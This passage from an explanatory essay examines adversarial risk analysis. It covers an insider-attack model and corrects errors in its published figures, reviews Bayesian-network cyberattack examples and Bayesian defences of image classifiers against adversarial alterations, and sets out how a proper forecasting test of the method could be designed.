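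More worryingly, the insider assumed in the ARA forecast chooses a large attack because it has only a 5% chance of success. He cares most about whether the organisation upgrades its defences, and he thinks it will probably do nothing after a failed attack but will almost certainly upgrade after a large successful one. On the average inputs, a large attack on anomaly detection is worth about 81 to him if it fails and −52 if it succeeds.

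Joshi and colleagues say that the insider is better off succeeding, so they presumably did not intend this. The organisation's utilities are also odd in that they make a large attack preferable to a small one, because large attacks are easier to detect and do no more damage when they succeed.

A more detailed version of the model includes the organisation's culture, which affects whether the organisation can block an attack before it starts. In this version, training is the best choice with either set of probabilities. However, the published ARA value for training is 14.4, while the inputs give about −1.3. The value for anomaly detection should be −8.2 instead of −7.2.

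The error changes which defence ranks first when Joshi and colleagues average the simple and detailed models, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Using the published figures, training scores 6.9 and anomaly detection −2.4. After correction, anomaly detection is narrowly ahead, at −3.1 to training's −4.1.

### Cyberattacks on a website

*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) uses Bayesian networks to automate the calculation of each side's best choice and to let the defender enter new observations as they arrive. The evidence consists of worked examples, and the attacker's behaviour is an assumption in all of them.

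In the simplest example, protection costs the defender 100, and a successful attack costs her 200. An attack succeeds with probability 0.8 without protection and 0.2 with it. The attacker pays 100 to attack and gains 200 if he succeeds, so he expects to make 60 against an unprotected target and lose 60 against a protected one. The model predicts with certainty that protection will deter him. It recommends protection because the defender would then lose only the 100 she spends on it, compared with an average of 160 otherwise.

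The prediction is certain because it uses single figures for the attacker's costs and gains. If a success were worth less than 125 to him, he would not attack even an unprotected target, and the defender would waste her money on protection. As long as protection is sure to deter him, she should buy it only if she thinks the probability that he would attack an unprotected target is above 0.625 (100/160).

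A larger example resembles Ekin and colleagues' problem of a competitor who may flood a website with traffic. Wang and Neil recommend that the defender buy 5 gigabits per second of protection, predict that the competitor will attack for all 30 days, and give the defender's utility as −3,605. Since that protection costs £3,600, her expected loss from a month of attacks would be £5.

That cannot be right. The competitor gains only what the defender loses, and pays £792 for each day of attack. Under the stated distributions, 30 days of attacks at that level of protection would cost the defender roughly £250,000. She would do much better to pay £4,800 for 10 gigabits of protection, which would make attacking unprofitable.

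In another example, the defender buys 12 hours of protection a day on Monday and predicts no attack on Tuesday. Wang and Neil then suppose she observes a 24-hour attack that day. The model recommends full protection on Wednesday, which seems sensible, but its assumptions about what the attacker wants don't change. An analyst who had started with several possible attackers could have used Tuesday's attack to learn which one she faced. The model can't do this because it gave every attack on Tuesday a probability of zero.

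### Altered images

Researchers can run far more tests when the target is a computer program. One example is a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, such as images of handwritten digits into the numbers 0 to 9. An attacker can make small changes to an image so that the classifier misreads it. The usual defence, *adversarial training*, trains the classifier on images altered to mislead it as much as possible.

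Ríos Insua, Naveiro and others reviewed Bayesian approaches to such attacks in 2023. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) replace the single worst alteration with a probability distribution over alterations, which plays much the same role as p(a | d). They tested several defences on a standard set of handwritten digits. The table gives the share of digits each program read correctly, with no attack and under an attack that searches for a damaging alteration in 50 steps.

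| Defence | No attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Standard adversarial training, one-step attacks | 87% | 14% |
| Training on one-step attacks with random variation | 96% | 67% |
| Training on a mixture of attack types | 97% | 70% |

The mixture did best of these, but it included the type of attack that the researchers used in the test. The third row is better evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps against an unfamiliar attack. That program trained on clean images and one-step attacks, like the one in the second row, but the attacks varied randomly. It read 67% of the digits correctly under the much stronger attack, compared with 14% for the program in the second row.

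These attacks react to the defence, because the attacking program uses the defended classifier to work out which changes will do the most damage. In that respect the experiment is closer to the defender's real problem than the insider and website examples. But Arce and colleagues chose the attacking programs and gave them a fixed aim, whereas a human attacker might give up, find another way in or do something else the researchers had not allowed for.

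### What a proper test would need

To test ARA's central prediction, a defender would have to record p(a | d) before introducing a measure and compare it with what attackers then did. She would need to specify in advance which options, places and period the test covers, including other targets and methods. She should also record forecasts from a fixed attack rate, an equilibrium analysis and experts' direct judgement as baselines. All the forecasts would have to stay secret until the test was over.

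The number of cases she needs depends on how far apart the forecasts are. Suppose she defends four targets like the one in the first ARA example, each facing a different attacker, and two of the attackers strike:

| Forecast | Attack probability | Chance of exactly two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack rate | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| ARA, attacker weighs his options | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| ARA, some attackers act from habit or at random | 0.54 | 0.37 |
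| Equilibrium with exact values | 0 | 0 |

The result is eleven times as likely under the first ARA forecast as under the fixed rate, and a single attack is enough to refute the equilibrium forecast. But the result provides almost no evidence about which ARA forecast is better. If 0.43 were correct, she would typically need about 120 targets before the evidence favoured it over 0.54 by 20 to 1. If the same attacker threatened all the targets, she would need even more, since his aims would affect every result.

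A defender can avoid confounding by choosing at random which targets to defend, but attackers might then move to undefended targets nearby. She could instead choose whole districts at random, far enough apart that few attackers would move between them, and count attacks of every relevant kind in each. Assigning measures at random would also let her score her forecasts for several measures, including doing nothing, whereas introducing one measure everywhere would test only the forecast for that measure.

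Attackers who give up are hard to count because they may leave no trace. An analyst can instead forecast events she can observe, such as whether each district has a burglary in a given month. She could not check directly whether a month without burglaries meant that burglars had been deterred or had never planned any, but the districts randomly chosen to go without the measure would show how many burglaries to expect.

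Car theft, burglary, poaching and routine cyberattacks are common enough for such a test. For rare plots, the defender could ask people to play the attacker, tell some of them about the defence, and compare their choices with forecasts she recorded beforehand. She could pay them for success and fine them for getting caught, but she could not threaten them with prison, so they might take risks that a real attacker would avoid.
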